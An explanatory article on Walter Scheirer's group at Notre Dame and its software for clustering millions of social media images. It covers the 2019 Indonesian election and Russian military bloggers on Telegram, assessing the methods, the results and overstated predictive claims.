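# Walter Scheirer's studies of political memes and image misinformation in elections

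## Who did the research and what it set out to learn

Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, studies how people fake, alter and share images online. He and his colleagues built software that sorts millions of social media pictures at a time into groups of related images. They used it to see which images circulated around the time of Indonesia's presidential election in April 2019 and, later, on Russian channels of the messaging service Telegram around the time of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

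Few researchers had looked at political pictures on this scale. *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 135 recent journal articles on misinformation, propaganda and fake news on social media, of which only nine dealt with images. Scheirer also argues from this work that crude and openly fake pictures matter more in politics than perfect forgeries. It is less clear whether his data support that claim, since a count of pictures does not measure their effect on people.

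### From forensics to memes

*Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, Brett Beasley's profile for Notre Dame's magazine, describes a former hacker who started university in international relations and found computer science by chance, through a laboratory job he took for the money. Scheirer then earned a doctorate focused on artificial intelligence, held a research fellowship at Harvard's Center for Brain Science, and joined Notre Dame in 2015. His laboratory specializes in "media integrity", which means finding out whether and how somebody has manipulated a picture or video.

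The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported two of the laboratory's projects on spotting manipulated media. During that work, Scheirer told Beasley, he noticed that many of his fellow computer scientists regarded anything manipulated as suspicious. That did not match his experience of the internet. Most of the altered images his team came across were parody or satire, often made for a small group that understood the joke, and often dangerous only when outsiders misunderstood it. He uses the term "participatory fakery" for fake media that ordinary people make, mostly as memes. He gave no count of the images in the interview, so his remark is better evidence of how his interests shifted than of how common harmless fakes are.

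Scheirer's collaborators come from computer science and peace studies. Tim Weninger, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, works on disinformation. William Theisen, the first author of the main image studies, was Scheirer's doctoral student, according to Red Hat Research's *university of notre dame* page. Daniel Moreira, then also at Notre Dame, had worked with Scheirer on tracing where the parts of an edited image come from. Michael Yankoski was writing a doctorate in theology and peace studies at Notre Dame's Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. He met Scheirer and Weninger on a panel about the ethics of AI, as the Kroc Institute recounts, and the three began looking for common ground between computer science and peace research. Ernesto Verdeja, a political scientist at the same institute, discussed a new project on manipulated political memes with Scheirer and Yankoski in the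 Kroc Institute's podcast episode *AI, Social Media, and Mass Violence Prevention* (2021). He later served as one of the subject experts on the Telegram study.

### Memes, doctored images and real images with false captions

A meme is an image, often with text, that people copy, alter and pass on. A familiar example is "Success Kid", a photograph of a small boy to which strangers keep adding new captions. In *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances*, the paper on the Indonesian election, Theisen, Brogan and colleagues (2020) adopt the media scholar Limor Shifman's idea of a meme genre, a family of memes that share an object, gesture, template or theme, though the whole images may look nothing alike. In Indonesia, candidates' supporters photographed themselves holding up one finger or two to show which place on the ballot they would vote for. Those photographs form a genre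 even though the people and settings differ.

Memes vary through mimicry and remix. In mimicry, people re-enact a scene, as in "planking", where they lie stiff and face down in unlikely places for the camera. In remix, they edit an existing image. For "Sad Keanu", they cut the actor Keanu Reeves out of one photograph and pasted him into many others.

Most remixes are openly altered images, such as a politician's head on a cartoon body, where anyone can see the editing. A doctored image is one whose content somebody altered to deceive. Ford, Yankoski and colleagues (2022), in *MEWS*, reproduce an example from Indonesian social media in which an editor added a hammer and sickle to the shirt of a person standing next to the presidential candidate Prabowo Subianto.

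A recontextualized image is unaltered but comes with a false account of what it shows or where or when it was taken. In 2020, for example, a viral video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a wire on the presidential debate stage, but the "wire" was a crease in his shirt. Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger opened a 2021 article with this case, and the Social Science Research Council's *Meme Warfare* reprints the passage. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with machine learning, such as a clip of a head of state saying something he never said.

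These categories are hard to separate cleanly because two of them depend on intention, which software can't observe. Scheirer notes that a joke among friends can mislead a stranger. In the Telegram study, Theisen and colleagues set the problem aside by asking whether an image had been manipulated, regardless of whether the people who posted it knew.

### What a manipulation detector can tell

Media forensics had mostly concentrated on doctored images, and its standard tool is a program that searches for inconsistencies in a picture's fine structure. JPEG, the usual photo format, compresses an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards detail that the eye hardly notices. A figure pasted in from another file has a different compression history from its surroundings. One common technique, error level analysis, compresses the picture again and maps where it changes most, on the reasoning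 that a recently added region has been compressed fewer times and still has detail to lose. Other detectors look for breaks in the noise that normally runs evenly across a photograph, or in the pattern a camera leaves when it works out full colour from a sensor that records a single value per pixel.

Tampering is much easier to detect in a clean file than in a picture from the internet. Social media platforms compress, resize and filter uploaded images, which can erase traces of tampering and leave new ones that look like it. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues, 2023), a study by Scheirer's group, found that detectors frequently mistake these changes for manipulation. It also points out that researchers had often tested detectors only on tampered images, which reveals little about how often detectors flag untouched ones.

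Even a flawless detector would reveal little about a meme, since it would only show that a person had added lettering to a photograph, which any viewer can see. Theisen and colleagues leave this kind of forensics out of their Indonesian study for that reason. A flawless detector would also correctly find nothing in the Biden video, because the footage is genuine. The sentence people attached to it is false, and catching that requires knowing what the camera filmed.

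One branch of forensics, provenance analysis, does carry over to the Indonesian study. It is used to determine which images borrow material from which others, and in what order. Moreira, Scheirer and several colleagues had published a large-scale method for it in 2018, along with a test collection of joke edits from Reddit, as part of DARPA's Media Forensics programme. The Indonesian study also looks for shared material, but it doesn't judge whether images are real or fake. Its software groups related pictures, and people then interpret them.

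### The early warning system

In 2020 Yankoski, Weninger and Scheirer proposed a use for such software in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. They wanted an AI early warning system for online disinformation, like the systems peace researchers had long built to watch for weapons build-ups or predict genocide. It would gather photographs, memes and videos from several social networks, check whether anyone had manipulated them, and alert its users to what the Kroc Institute calls "emerging malicious trends". The institute's account does not specify how many copies, or how fast a rise, would trigger an alert, or who would decide that a trend was malicious.

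The system would warn journalists and election monitors in real time, according to the University of Notre Dame's announcement of the project, *Early warning system being built to fight disinformation online*. Peace researchers would help choose which countries to watch by identifying places where disinformation was likely to affect an election or lead to violence.

The Indonesian study shows that software can find campaigns in a collection of images after an election, but it did not test whether software can find them in time. The team collected images over the year and continued until May 31, 2019, six weeks after election day. Theisen and colleagues write that their findings emerged only once they had run the software on the full collection, and their analysis ignored the dates of the posts. The Kroc Institute says Scheirer and Weninger had already used their early warning system to monitor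 Twitter and Instagram in the run-up to the vote, which makes the study sound more like live monitoring than it was.

In its 2020 announcement, the university said the system was in research and development and was being evaluated for operational use. MEWS (Misinformation Early Warning System) came next, and Weninger, Yankoski, Theisen and others described it in the 2022 paper. Scheirer is not an author of that paper, but it builds on the proposal he co-wrote. MEWS collects images and video by searching for keywords that partner media organizations supply. It then extracts faces, objects, text and signs of manipulation, and links pictures that share any of these in a large graph.

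The trigger is more definite in this version. The software first finds a manipulation that is new to its collection, then checks whether images with that manipulation begin to trend on one or more platforms. Ford and colleagues take the combination as a sign of a disinformation campaign.

I'd treat a flag from this rule only as a reason to look at the image. The rule would flag a great deal of satire, because a good joke is also a new manipulation that spreads quickly. It would also miss recontextualized photographs, which contain no manipulation, even though Ford and colleagues themselves expected future campaigns to rely on out-of-context photographs as well as low-effort memes. For those photographs, the useful part of MEWS is the graph. A fact-checker can upload a suspicious image and see what it resembles, which may turn up an earlier copy with a different story attached.

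The team built a beta version. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, visitors could browse tens of millions of images and other media from Indonesian Facebook, Instagram and Twitter through an interface like an online map. The developers expected fact-checkers, journalists, human rights observers and perhaps governments to act on what it found. They report no trial of the warnings and give no figures for campaigns caught early or for false alarms.

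### Why Indonesia, and who paid

Indonesia suited the researchers because it is a large, diverse, middle-income democracy with many internet users, and much of its population was fairly new to the internet. Theisen and colleagues hoped the results would help model what might happen in similar democracies, though a single country is limited evidence for that. They could also compare the images with opinion polls and the official result. The incumbent, Joko Widodo, had run against Prabowo Subianto in 2014 and beat him again with over 55 percent of the vote. Prabowo's side alleged fraud, at least six people died in the protests that followed, and the government temporarily blocked social media.

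CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization with ties to most of the country's large news outlets, helped the team identify which hashtags and accounts to collect from. This local knowledge was valuable, but the collection therefore reflects the places fact-checkers were already watching and is not a random sample of what Indonesians saw.

Most of the money came from the American government. DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) supported the Indonesian study, and the chip maker NVIDIA gave hardware. One joint DARPA and Air Force agreement also supported MEWS and a revised version of the sorting software. *Motif Mining* (Theisen, Gonzalez Cedre and colleagues, 2022) tested the revised version on the Indonesian images, Reddit jokes and pictures from Telegram.

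The group has published a study of this kind on only one election, Indonesia's; the Telegram study is about a war. Scheirer said in 2020 that his team was collecting data on that year's American presidential race, but the online bibliography *Walter J. Scheirer*, which lists at least 166 papers up to 2025, has no title that mentions that race, Brazil or India.

The Indonesian paper mentions Brazil only once, in reference to the gun gesture that Jair Bolsonaro made his signature in the 2018 presidential campaign. Other teams counted the Brazilian and Indian images. The Indian count appears in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), a study of WhatsApp groups.

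## How the software sorts millions of images

In *Automatic Discovery of Political Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (2021), the published version of the Indonesian study, Theisen, Brogan and colleagues sorted more than two million images from Twitter and Instagram. They had no labelled examples, so the software had to group the images from their pixels alone.

### Whole images and small patches

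A computer can compare pictures once it has turned them into lists of numbers. A global feature is a single list that describes the whole image. PHASH, for instance, summarizes a picture's overall appearance in a short fingerprint that barely changes when somebody resizes the file or alters a few words of text. VGG is a neural network for recognizing objects, and the numbers it computes in the process can also serve as a global feature. Comparing images by these numbers tends to group pictures of the same type of thing, such as airplanes of different shapes. A local feature describes one small patch, and a single image can have thousands of them.

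Local features suit memes because the part that two memes share can be tiny. One cluster in the Indonesian study consists of otherwise different pictures that all carry the number 01, Joko Widodo's number on the ballot. A crowd at a rally and a studio portrait with the same "01" badge in a corner would have almost nothing in common as whole images, so a global method would place them far apart. A local method can link them because the patches over the digits look nearly the same. In *Motif Mining*, Theisen and colleagues report that the software similarly grouped very different photographs of Indonesians at ballot boxes because every box had the logo of the KPU, the election commission.

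### From patches to clusters

The software records up to 2,500 patches per image with a method called SURF (Speeded-Up Robust Features). SURF picks out distinctive points, such as corners and blobs, and describes the changes in brightness around each one, normally in 64 numbers. The description stays much the same if somebody rotates the picture or changes the lighting.

Two million images with 2,500 patches each would produce five billion of these lists, which would fill more than a terabyte. The software therefore keeps them in a compressed index. It divides the lists into regions, each built around a typical example, and replaces the exact numbers with short codes. To find patches that resemble a given one, it searches only the nearest regions. The search is fast but approximate, so it can miss a true match.

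Comparing every image with every other would still mean about two trillion pairs. Theisen and colleagues instead used a random 10 percent of the images as queries. For each query, the software looks up similar patches in the index, traces them back to the images they came from, and returns 100 matching images. For two million images, that means 200,000 queries and at most 20 million matches. But an image that is neither a query nor a match for one ends up with no links, so the software has no basis for placing it anywhere.

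The software puts the match scores into a matrix with one row and one column per image. Each cell holds the score for two images, and nearly all the cells are zero. The matrix also describes a network in which images are points and scores are the strengths of the links between them.

Spectral clustering then turns this network into a map that can be divided into groups. If A is the matrix of scores and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each image's scores, the method computes L = D − A. It uses some of L's eigenvectors (the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks) as coordinates, which place strongly linked images close together. An older method, K-means, then divides the map into K groups. It places K centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Someone must choose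 K in advance, without knowing how many meme genres an election will produce.

### The impostor test

The team had no correct grouping to compare the clusters against, so they used human judgment to test them. In the impostor test, a person sees five images, four from one cluster and an impostor from another. The person has to pick the impostor, which should be easy if the other four clearly belong together. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

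Theisen and colleagues report that 1,838 annotators were 51.21 percent accurate on the full collection. If people either spotted the impostor or guessed blindly, which is a simplification, they spotted it about 39 percent of the time and got their other correct answers by luck. That is far better than chance, but many pictures in these clusters are likely to have no obvious connection to their neighbours. The score may also understate the quality of clusters that depend on local knowledge. A person who doesn't know that 01 is a ballot number could easily overlook what four pictures share.

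The test is also limited because it measures only whether the images in a cluster look related, not whether the cluster is complete. Software could split one genre into ten neat clusters without lowering its score.

### Does the weighting tip the comparison?

The team also compared its local method with VGG and PHASH on a smaller set of 44,612 Indonesian images. VGG and PHASH each put about 95 percent of the images into a single cluster. VGG still had a higher simple average than the local method, 80.61 percent against 62.42 percent, but its high score came from the remaining small clusters, which held very few of the images.

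Theisen and colleagues therefore weighted each cluster's accuracy by the number of images in it, so a cluster of 1,000 images counted 100 times as much as a cluster of ten. VGG's accuracy fell to 26.79 percent, while the local method's fell only to 57.25 percent. These figures are consistent with VGG having put most of the images into one huge, mixed cluster. If its small clusters held 5 percent of the images and were about 80 percent accurate, the huge one must have been about 24 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing.

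Weighting each cluster by the number of images in it is fair for the job the team had in mind. Software that leaves 95 percent of a collection in one heap hasn't sorted it, and a simple average doesn't show this because it counts every cluster equally. But the weighting reverses the ranking, and it doesn't suit every user. A journalist looking for a few clear trends could ignore the heap and might well prefer VGG's small, tidy clusters.

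By the same standard, the local method failed on Reddit. The team ran it on images from a forum called Photoshop Battles, where people compete to make the funniest edit of a photograph. It scored 72.39 percent on the simple average and 16.15 percent after weighting, which is below chance. In the later paper, Theisen and colleagues quote the team's explanation that the images were so complex that annotators found "connections that weren't intended to link images". That may explain why the task was hard, but not why weighting lowered the score by 56 points. Weighting can lower the score that far only if most of the images are in clusters where people did very badly, as happened with VGG in Indonesia. Patch matching probably benefits from the logos, numbers and campaign templates that recur in election images. Photoshop Battles images have less repetition, since people paste a piece of one picture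 into many different scenes.

### What *Motif Mining* changed

*Motif Mining*, published in its final form in 2023, keeps the same outline but changes most of the steps, and it calls the clusters motifs. The main addition is a global "tag". The software computes one feature for the whole image, shrinks it to 16 numbers, and adds those to the 64 numbers that describe each patch, for a total of 80. Two patches now count as close only if they look alike and the images around them are not too different.

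Theisen and colleagues added the tag because SURF on its own often ranked images with smaller, subtler matches above near-duplicates. People notice overall resemblance at once, and an analyst who wants to know whether a militia has started posting edited pictures of tanks needs the software to detect that resemblance too.

The revised software also leaves no image without links. It queries a random batch of unlinked images, adds the matches to the network, and repeats with those still unlinked until none remain. This takes less computation than querying every image. The team moved much of the work to graphics processors, which made the whole process about ten times faster. Even so, processing the 44,612 Indonesian images with the combined features took roughly 12 hours on one machine, including about eight hours to build the network. The 2023 paper did not repeat the run on two million images.

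It does give an exact formula for the match score. Each pair of matching patches has a distance d, which is zero if their descriptions are identical. The similarity between a query and another image is the sum, over all their matching patches, of

1 − tanh(d)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which starts at 0 and levels off towards 1 as d grows. A perfect match therefore adds 1 to the score and a very distant one adds almost nothing. If two images have three matching patches, at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, the matches contribute about 0.900, 0.538 and 0.036, for a total of 1.474.

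Because the formula is a sum, weak matches can add up. Twenty-five patches at distance 2.0 add as much to the score as one at distance 0.1. Two cluttered pictures can therefore score fairly high from many vague resemblances, while two plain pictures that share one emblem score little more than 1. The software keeps the 50 highest-scoring images for each query, which removes some of this noise.

### The results of the new human tests

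Theisen and colleagues tried 84 setups on each of three collections: the Indonesian images, the Reddit images and 16,433 pictures from Telegram. For each setup, 50 online workers each answered 25 questions, five of which were controls. That leaves 1,000 scored answers per setup, so differences of a point or two between setups mean little.

The table compares the weighted scores from 2021 with scores from the new software, rounded to whole percentages. The middle column shows scores when the software still uses spectral clustering but builds the network differently. The last column gives the best result with any type of clustering.

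| Collection and feature | 2021 study | New network, spectral clustering | Best new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, PHASH | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| Indonesia, VGG | 27% | 50% | 77% |
| Indonesia, SURF | 57% | 45% | 61% |
| Reddit, PHASH | none | 24% | 39% |
| Reddit, VGG | none | 25% | 64% |
| Reddit, SURF | 16% | 40% | 40% |

VGG's rise from 27 to 77 percent on the Indonesian images weakens the case that the 2021 study made for local features. VGG's earlier score was low largely because of how the software linked its matches and split them into groups. The 77 percent is the highest score among several variants and partly reflects luck, but a simpler variant still reached 67 percent, higher than any result for SURF alone.

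Global features have a different weakness. With them, the network always split into exactly as many separate pieces as the index had regions, whether the team set that number to 128 or 1,024. The pieces only reproduced the divisions the software had made when it built the index. Adding the tag to local features split the images into more and finer groups.

The highest scores came from SURF with a tag from MobileNet, a smaller neural network that serves the same purpose as VGG. With a technique called Markov clustering, this combination scored 93.81 percent on the Indonesian images and 79.91 percent on Telegram. Theisen and colleagues warn against relying on these scores. The test needs at least four images from one cluster, so it skipped thousands of hard-to-place images that Markov clustering had put into clusters of their own. In the 93.81 percent run, only about a fifth of the clusters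 were large enough to test, and those contained mostly near-duplicates. In 2021 the hard cases had collected in one giant cluster and lowered the weighted score, but this time the score left them out.

For practical use the team recommends Louvain clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. With Louvain, the combined features scored 67 percent on Indonesia, 66 percent on Telegram and 56 percent on Reddit. These scores, the most relevant for judging the software, are good but not spectacular. MobileNet features without any local patches scored 65, 73 and 58 percent under the same conditions, so the patches brought no clear gain in accuracy on this test. They did sort the images more finely, producing about 1,600 clusters of Indonesian images instead of 256, and they linked remixes that look different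 overall. Finer sorting also makes the test harder, because the impostor may come from a closely related cluster.

### Captions, truth and double membership

Neither version of the software uses the text of a post, and both process lettering inside a picture as shapes rather than words. As a result, the software may fail to match two memes that have the same joke in different fonts, and it can match two unrelated screenshots because the same button appears in each.

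Because the software sorts images without their captions, it puts a genuine photograph in the same cluster whether the story attached to it is true or false. One Indonesian cluster contains pictures of vote tallies that Prabowo's campaign offered as evidence of fraud. It was up to the courts to decide whether the pictures showed fraud.

The software also assigns each image to exactly one cluster, which works poorly for memes that borrow from several genres. *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity* (Bloem and Ilievski, 2025) gives the example of a man at a table with a sign, a popular template for stating a provocative opinion. In this version, the sign includes "stonks", a catchword from a different meme about the stock market. The image belongs with both the other sign pictures and the other stonks memes, but a method that allows only one cluster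 per image loses one of those connections.

### Newer methods that combine images and text

Scheirer's group next studied captions. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and texts in a common space so that a picture lies near a sentence that describes it. In *C-CLIP*, Theisen and Scheirer (2023) point out that social media captions rarely describe the image. A photograph of an elephant is more likely to come with news about poaching than with the words "an elephant next to a tree". Given a caption and 1,000 candidate images, CLIP-type models ranked the correct image first about 65 percent of the time for ordinary descriptions, but at most 13 percent of the time for Russian-language Telegram posts. Retraining on two million Telegram pairs raised that to 30 percent.

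The improvement did not carry over to tweets about protests in Brazil, where the retrained model scored 1.4 percent, worse than the models it was meant to replace. A team that wanted to follow elections in several countries this way would probably need new training data for each country.

Bloem and Ilievski stayed closer to the older design, keeping its tanh formula and impostor test. They added separate measures for text, faces and colours, and changed the order of work. Their software first groups the most similar images into small, tight clusters that serve as templates, then assigns each further image to the template it matches best. After the software sorted 11,000 memes, people picked the impostor 86.5 percent of the time, against 49.1 percent for standard clustering of the same features, with larger clusters given more weight in both scores. However, these memes were much easier to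 sort than an election feed would be, because they came from a meme encyclopedia and a Reddit meme forum and were the best matches out of nearly 21,000. Bloem and Ilievski also covered lettering before running SURF, so that fonts would not create false links. In Indonesia, that step might well have eliminated the "01" cluster.

Other researchers now group images with CLIP and similar models, then label the groups with a language model. Steffen (2025), in *More than Memes*, sorted posts from German-language conspiracy channels on Telegram and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash name the groups. This took 15 minutes instead of about four hours by hand. The clustering method avoided putting unrelated images into one huge group, but it did so by leaving 35 percent of the images unassigned. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) annotates memes with models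 that process both images and text, instead of the usual chain of separate programs.

Labels of this type can miss the joke. For *Strong men create good memes*, Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) collected 404,013 images from Russian far-right Telegram channels, grouped those that showed leading politicians, and had a model caption them. The captions for Putin and Zelensky shared many words, such as "military" and "suit", although the memes presented the two men very differently. The model described the literal content of each picture and missed irony and visual metaphor, so one of the researchers went through all the images in each cluster by hand. The model was a small one from the Qwen2-VL family, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is also several generations old, so neither study is a good guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

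## What the images showed in Indonesia and on Russian Telegram

Between May 31, 2018 and May 31, 2019, Theisen and colleagues collected 174,328 images from Twitter and 1,851,411 from Instagram. With help from fact-checkers at CekFakta, they chose 11 hashtags and three accounts to follow on Twitter, and 15 hashtags and five accounts on Instagram. More than nine in ten of the images came from Instagram, so the findings mostly describe public Instagram posts under a handful of election hashtags.

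These two million images can't show what share of Indonesia's election images overall was false. Fact-checkers know the hashtags where rumours gather, which probably raises the share of falsehoods in the collection. Popular hashtags also attract people with something to sell, which lowers it, and the collection doesn't show which effect is larger. It also leaves out Facebook and private messaging groups.

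Nobody checked all the images for accuracy, so the share of false images in the whole collection is unknown. A team of undergraduates sorted the clusters by subject, so a "political" cluster could contain campaign posters, true reports and false ones.

The software produced 7,691 clusters, averaging about 263 images each. The students labelled a first batch in their own words, and the researchers turned the most common labels into five broad categories. Advertisements made up 21.5 percent of the clusters and photographs of dyed fingers 9.5 percent. The other three categories were political images, pictures of tweets or other text, and clusters with no obvious theme, and each made up between 17.6 and 26.8 percent.

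These are percentages of clusters, which can differ a lot from percentages of images. In the team's smaller set of 44,612 Indonesian pictures, the largest cluster held 7,093 images and the smallest held eight. The software also leaves people a lot of work in grouping related clusters. The dyed-finger pictures are a single genre, but they were spread across about 730 of the 7,691 clusters (9.5 percent), and a person had to recognize that those clusters belonged together.

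### From inked fingers to disputed tally sheets

Indonesians dip a finger in ink after voting so that nobody can vote twice. On election day, many posted a photograph of their inked finger to encourage others to vote. These photographs, which are mimicry rather than remix, were the most recognizable genre in the collection and had nothing to do with deception. Theisen and colleagues, aware of the bad reputation of political memes, called such a large celebration of democracy "unexpected and encouraging".

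Other clusters contained police public service announcements that warned people about fake news and propaganda. The software grouped them because they all showed the emblems of regional police forces.

The images included plenty of jokes. One meme used the word "tuman" to make fun of foolish things that people are bound to do again, and another cluster mocked a gaffe by Prabowo. Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, was also mocked. In *Political Internet Memes in Indonesia*, Mahadian and Hashim studied a meme that called him "planga-plongo", roughly "gawping". They describe the mockery of the president in 2019 as massive, enough to push the government towards regulating insults to its leaders. They studied only one meme, so their work can't show which candidate was mocked more.

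More than a fifth of the clusters were advertising, including pictures for supplements that supposedly make people taller. Sellers had most likely attached popular election hashtags to reach a bigger audience. The advertisements are a nuisance for anyone hoping to monitor an election this way.

Two clusters bear more directly on misinformation. One contained images with the claim that a truck had run over a man, along with a fact-checker's image showing that this had not happened. Grouping these images together helps journalists find the correction alongside the claim. It also makes cluster size a poor measure of how far a falsehood has spread, since every copy of the correction adds to the cluster.

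The other contained photographs of vote tally sheets, which Prabowo's side offered as proof of a rigged count. Theisen and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had altered the sheets. Somebody might have changed the numbers in a photograph, a polling official might have made an honest mistake on a real sheet, or the sheet might have been correct and the accusation false. Deciding between these would require the original sheets and the official count for the same polling stations. A better image detector would help only with identifying altered photographs.

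The researchers also suggest that the public believed the fraud images, citing the protests after the election as evidence. This inference is weak, since people may have protested because Prabowo told them he had been cheated, whether or not they ever saw a tally sheet. The team did not survey anyone, and its analysis ignored the dates of the posts, so it could not show that the pictures had circulated widely before the protests began.

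### The surge on Telegram

The team's work on Telegram does use dates. In *Motif Mining*, Theisen and colleagues grouped pictures of fighter jets and other aircraft from an early Telegram collection and noted that a rise in militaristic images "might prefigure action in a conflict". Their later study examined this idea quantitatively.

For that study, Theisen and colleagues downloaded the full posting history of 989 Telegram accounts run by Russian "milbloggers", people who post almost exclusively about a war. Experts on the region chose accounts that focused on Russia and Ukraine. By May 2023 the collection held 5,318,446 posts and 3,264,819 images, the oldest from 2015.

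The main result, according to the paper's summary, is that the bloggers' posts increased by 8,925 percent and their images by 5,352 percent in the two weeks before the full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022. That would be about 90 times as many posts as before and nearly 55 times as many images.

The body of the paper gives the same two percentages for a different comparison, between posts before the invasion and posts after it. The team used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before a known event and estimates how far later numbers depart from it. Before the invasion, posts were already growing by 1.36 percent a day and images by 0.76 percent. On this description, the 8,925 and 5,352 percent figures measure a jump that came with the war rather than a build-up to it.

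Other counts in the paper make the "two weeks before" reading hard to sustain. From February 15 to March 15, 2021, the accounts posted 34,105 images, or about 1,176 a day. At fifty-five times that rate, they would have posted more than 570,000 images in the nine days from February 15 to 23, 2022. The team counted only 144,048 images for the whole month from February 15 to March 15, 2022, which includes 20 days after the invasion had begun. That is about four times the total for the same weeks in 2021.

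Another part of the analysis gives better evidence of an early rise. The team searched for the date when posting departed from its earlier trend and found February 4, nearly three weeks before the invasion. They report that between then and February 22, posts increased by 259 percent a day and posts with images by 76 percent a day. These can't be ordinary growth rates either, since 76 percent daily growth over 18 days would multiply the number of posts with images by more than 26,000. They may be percentages of the old trend, though the paper does not say so. I'd accept the direction and rough date of the change, but I wouldn't rely on the percentages.

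The journal *Information, Communication & Society* later published the study as *Visual narratives and political instability*, by Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues. The abstract repeats both percentages, still places them in the two weeks before the invasion, and states that the study does not address where the activity came from. In the earlier version, the team had likewise said that they did not evaluate malice or coordination.

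The publicity was less careful than the paper. In Sieff's *Experts say use of political memes are a predictor of political violence* (2024), a university press release, Tim Weninger calls the rise "a massive campaign", which implies an organizer, but the study did not look for one. A year later, in *Memes can serve as strong indicators of coming mass violence*, Weninger and Verdeja (2025) wrote that manipulated images had increased by more than 5,000 percent, but the paper's figure covers images of every kind.

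### What the experts found in the pictures

The team ran its sorting software on the 144,048 images the bloggers posted in the month around the invasion and got 1,988 clusters. Two experts who read Ukrainian and Russian examined a random sample of 362 clusters. They first identified each cluster's centre, the most frequent group of near-identical pictures, which was often one image that several accounts had reposted. They then judged whether that image was politically salient. To qualify, it had to concern something that stood out from routine war news and might affect the course of the war, which ruled out ordinary air raid alarms.

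The two experts worked separately and disagreed on six clusters. One showed a Russian aircraft that Ukrainians had shot down, which one expert thought important and the other thought routine because Ukraine had shot down several hundred. In the end they judged 33 clusters salient, about 9 percent of the sample. Because the sample was random, the share among all 1,988 clusters is probably within three percentage points of that.

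The experts described three ways such images might feed a conflict. Some strengthen solidarity within a group, some present the opposing group as a threat or as less than human, and some create what the team calls epistemic insecurity, a state in which people no longer trust evidence or agree on how to judge it. One image can do more than one of these. The experts were interpreting the images' content, and the study did not measure whether viewers changed their minds.

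The published examples are surprising for a study of Russian propaganda, because so many of them favour Ukraine:

- a stamp that celebrates a Ukrainian serviceman's obscene reply to a Russian warship
- a Ukrainian minister with equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service
- a Czech magazine cover with Putin up to his neck in blood
- a false story that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio had given Ukraine $10 million
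- a joke about the "Ghost of Kyiv", a rumoured Ukrainian fighter ace, with Putin's face on the pilot

A fake message announcing the surrender of Ukraine's 57th Brigade fits the idea of Russian propaganda better.

Part of the explanation may be that the milbloggers are a mixed group. Helin's *Interpreting the Russian milblogger ecosystem* describes frontline reporters, nationalist commentators, hobby analysts and people who just pass on material from elsewhere, and says they often quarrel with one another. A Russian blogger might also post a Ukrainian meme to mock it. The sorting software ignores captions, so it can't tell mockery from approval.

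The timing of the examples matters even more for the argument about prediction, because the pictures react to a war that had already started. The reply to the warship dates from the first day of the invasion, and the rumours about the fighter ace and the DiCaprio donation spread in the weeks that followed. The experts examined no comparable sample from January 2022 or from a quiet year, so the study cannot show whether politically salient images became more common before the invasion. The press release nevertheless describes a sharp increase in "politically salient imagery" before the conflict, although the team measured posting of all kinds in that period.

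The paper made one comparison across years, using two detection programs to estimate what share of each image's pixels had been altered, in images from the same four weeks of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The share was highest in 2022, and the difference was statistically significant. But with 295,867 images, even a very small difference would be significant, and the paper sets no threshold at which an image counts as manipulated. VidalMata and colleagues found that these programs often flag a platform's own compression as tampering. Because the 2022 period runs to March 15, the result can't show that editing increased before the invasion rather than during it.

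### Does a surge predict violence?

In the press release, Weninger says that the rise shows "predictive power", that such surges are "precursors to an eruption of violence", and that the study is "proof" that propaganda on social media predicts violence. But even if the increase from February 4 is real, it comes from a single war, and the team knew when that war began when it analysed the data.

A warning sign is useful if it appears before most outbreaks of violence and seldom appears otherwise. The study includes one case in which a surge came before a war. But Weninger himself tells Sieff that he saw no build-up of politically salient content before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, only an increase afterwards. He reasonably takes this as a reminder that not every conflict is preceded by a barrage of posts. Still, that leaves one case in which the warning sign appeared and one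 in which it didn't, and nobody has counted how often a surge occurs without violence following.

The team could use its archive to run at least one test for false alarms. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine, which made Western governments worry about an invasion, and then pulled some of the troops back. If the milbloggers' posting soared then too, a surge would be a sign of tension, which usually doesn't end in invasion. Theisen and colleagues report no such test.

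The two cases suggest why surges might come before some wars and not others. By early February 2022, the Russian build-up was on front pages around the world, and military bloggers had plenty to discuss. Hamas, by contrast, prepared its attack in secret. If posting rises when the public expects a war, a surge provides mostly the same warning as the newspapers. This is a guess from two examples, but it fits them at least as well as the idea that propaganda helps make violence possible.

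Other researchers have read similar curves the same way. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) found that activity on Reddit climbed from late 2025 to a peak in early 2026, with Telegram following a similar pattern, and took this as a sign that both communities "respond to emerging geopolitical developments". *Evolution of wartime discourse on Telegram* (2025), a study of politicians' channels, reports that the number of Ukrainian politicians posting in Russian surged around the 2022 invasion. The study counts channels by quarter, so it can't separate the weeks before the invasion from the weeks after, but it shows that a burst of activity need not come from the aggressor's side.

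People also record war as it happens. *Motif Mining* quotes a report that Ukraine's defence minister was calling on people to share images of the Russian assault, while a local Telegram channel asked its 400,000 subscribers to film passing Russian troops so that Ukrainian fighters could find them.

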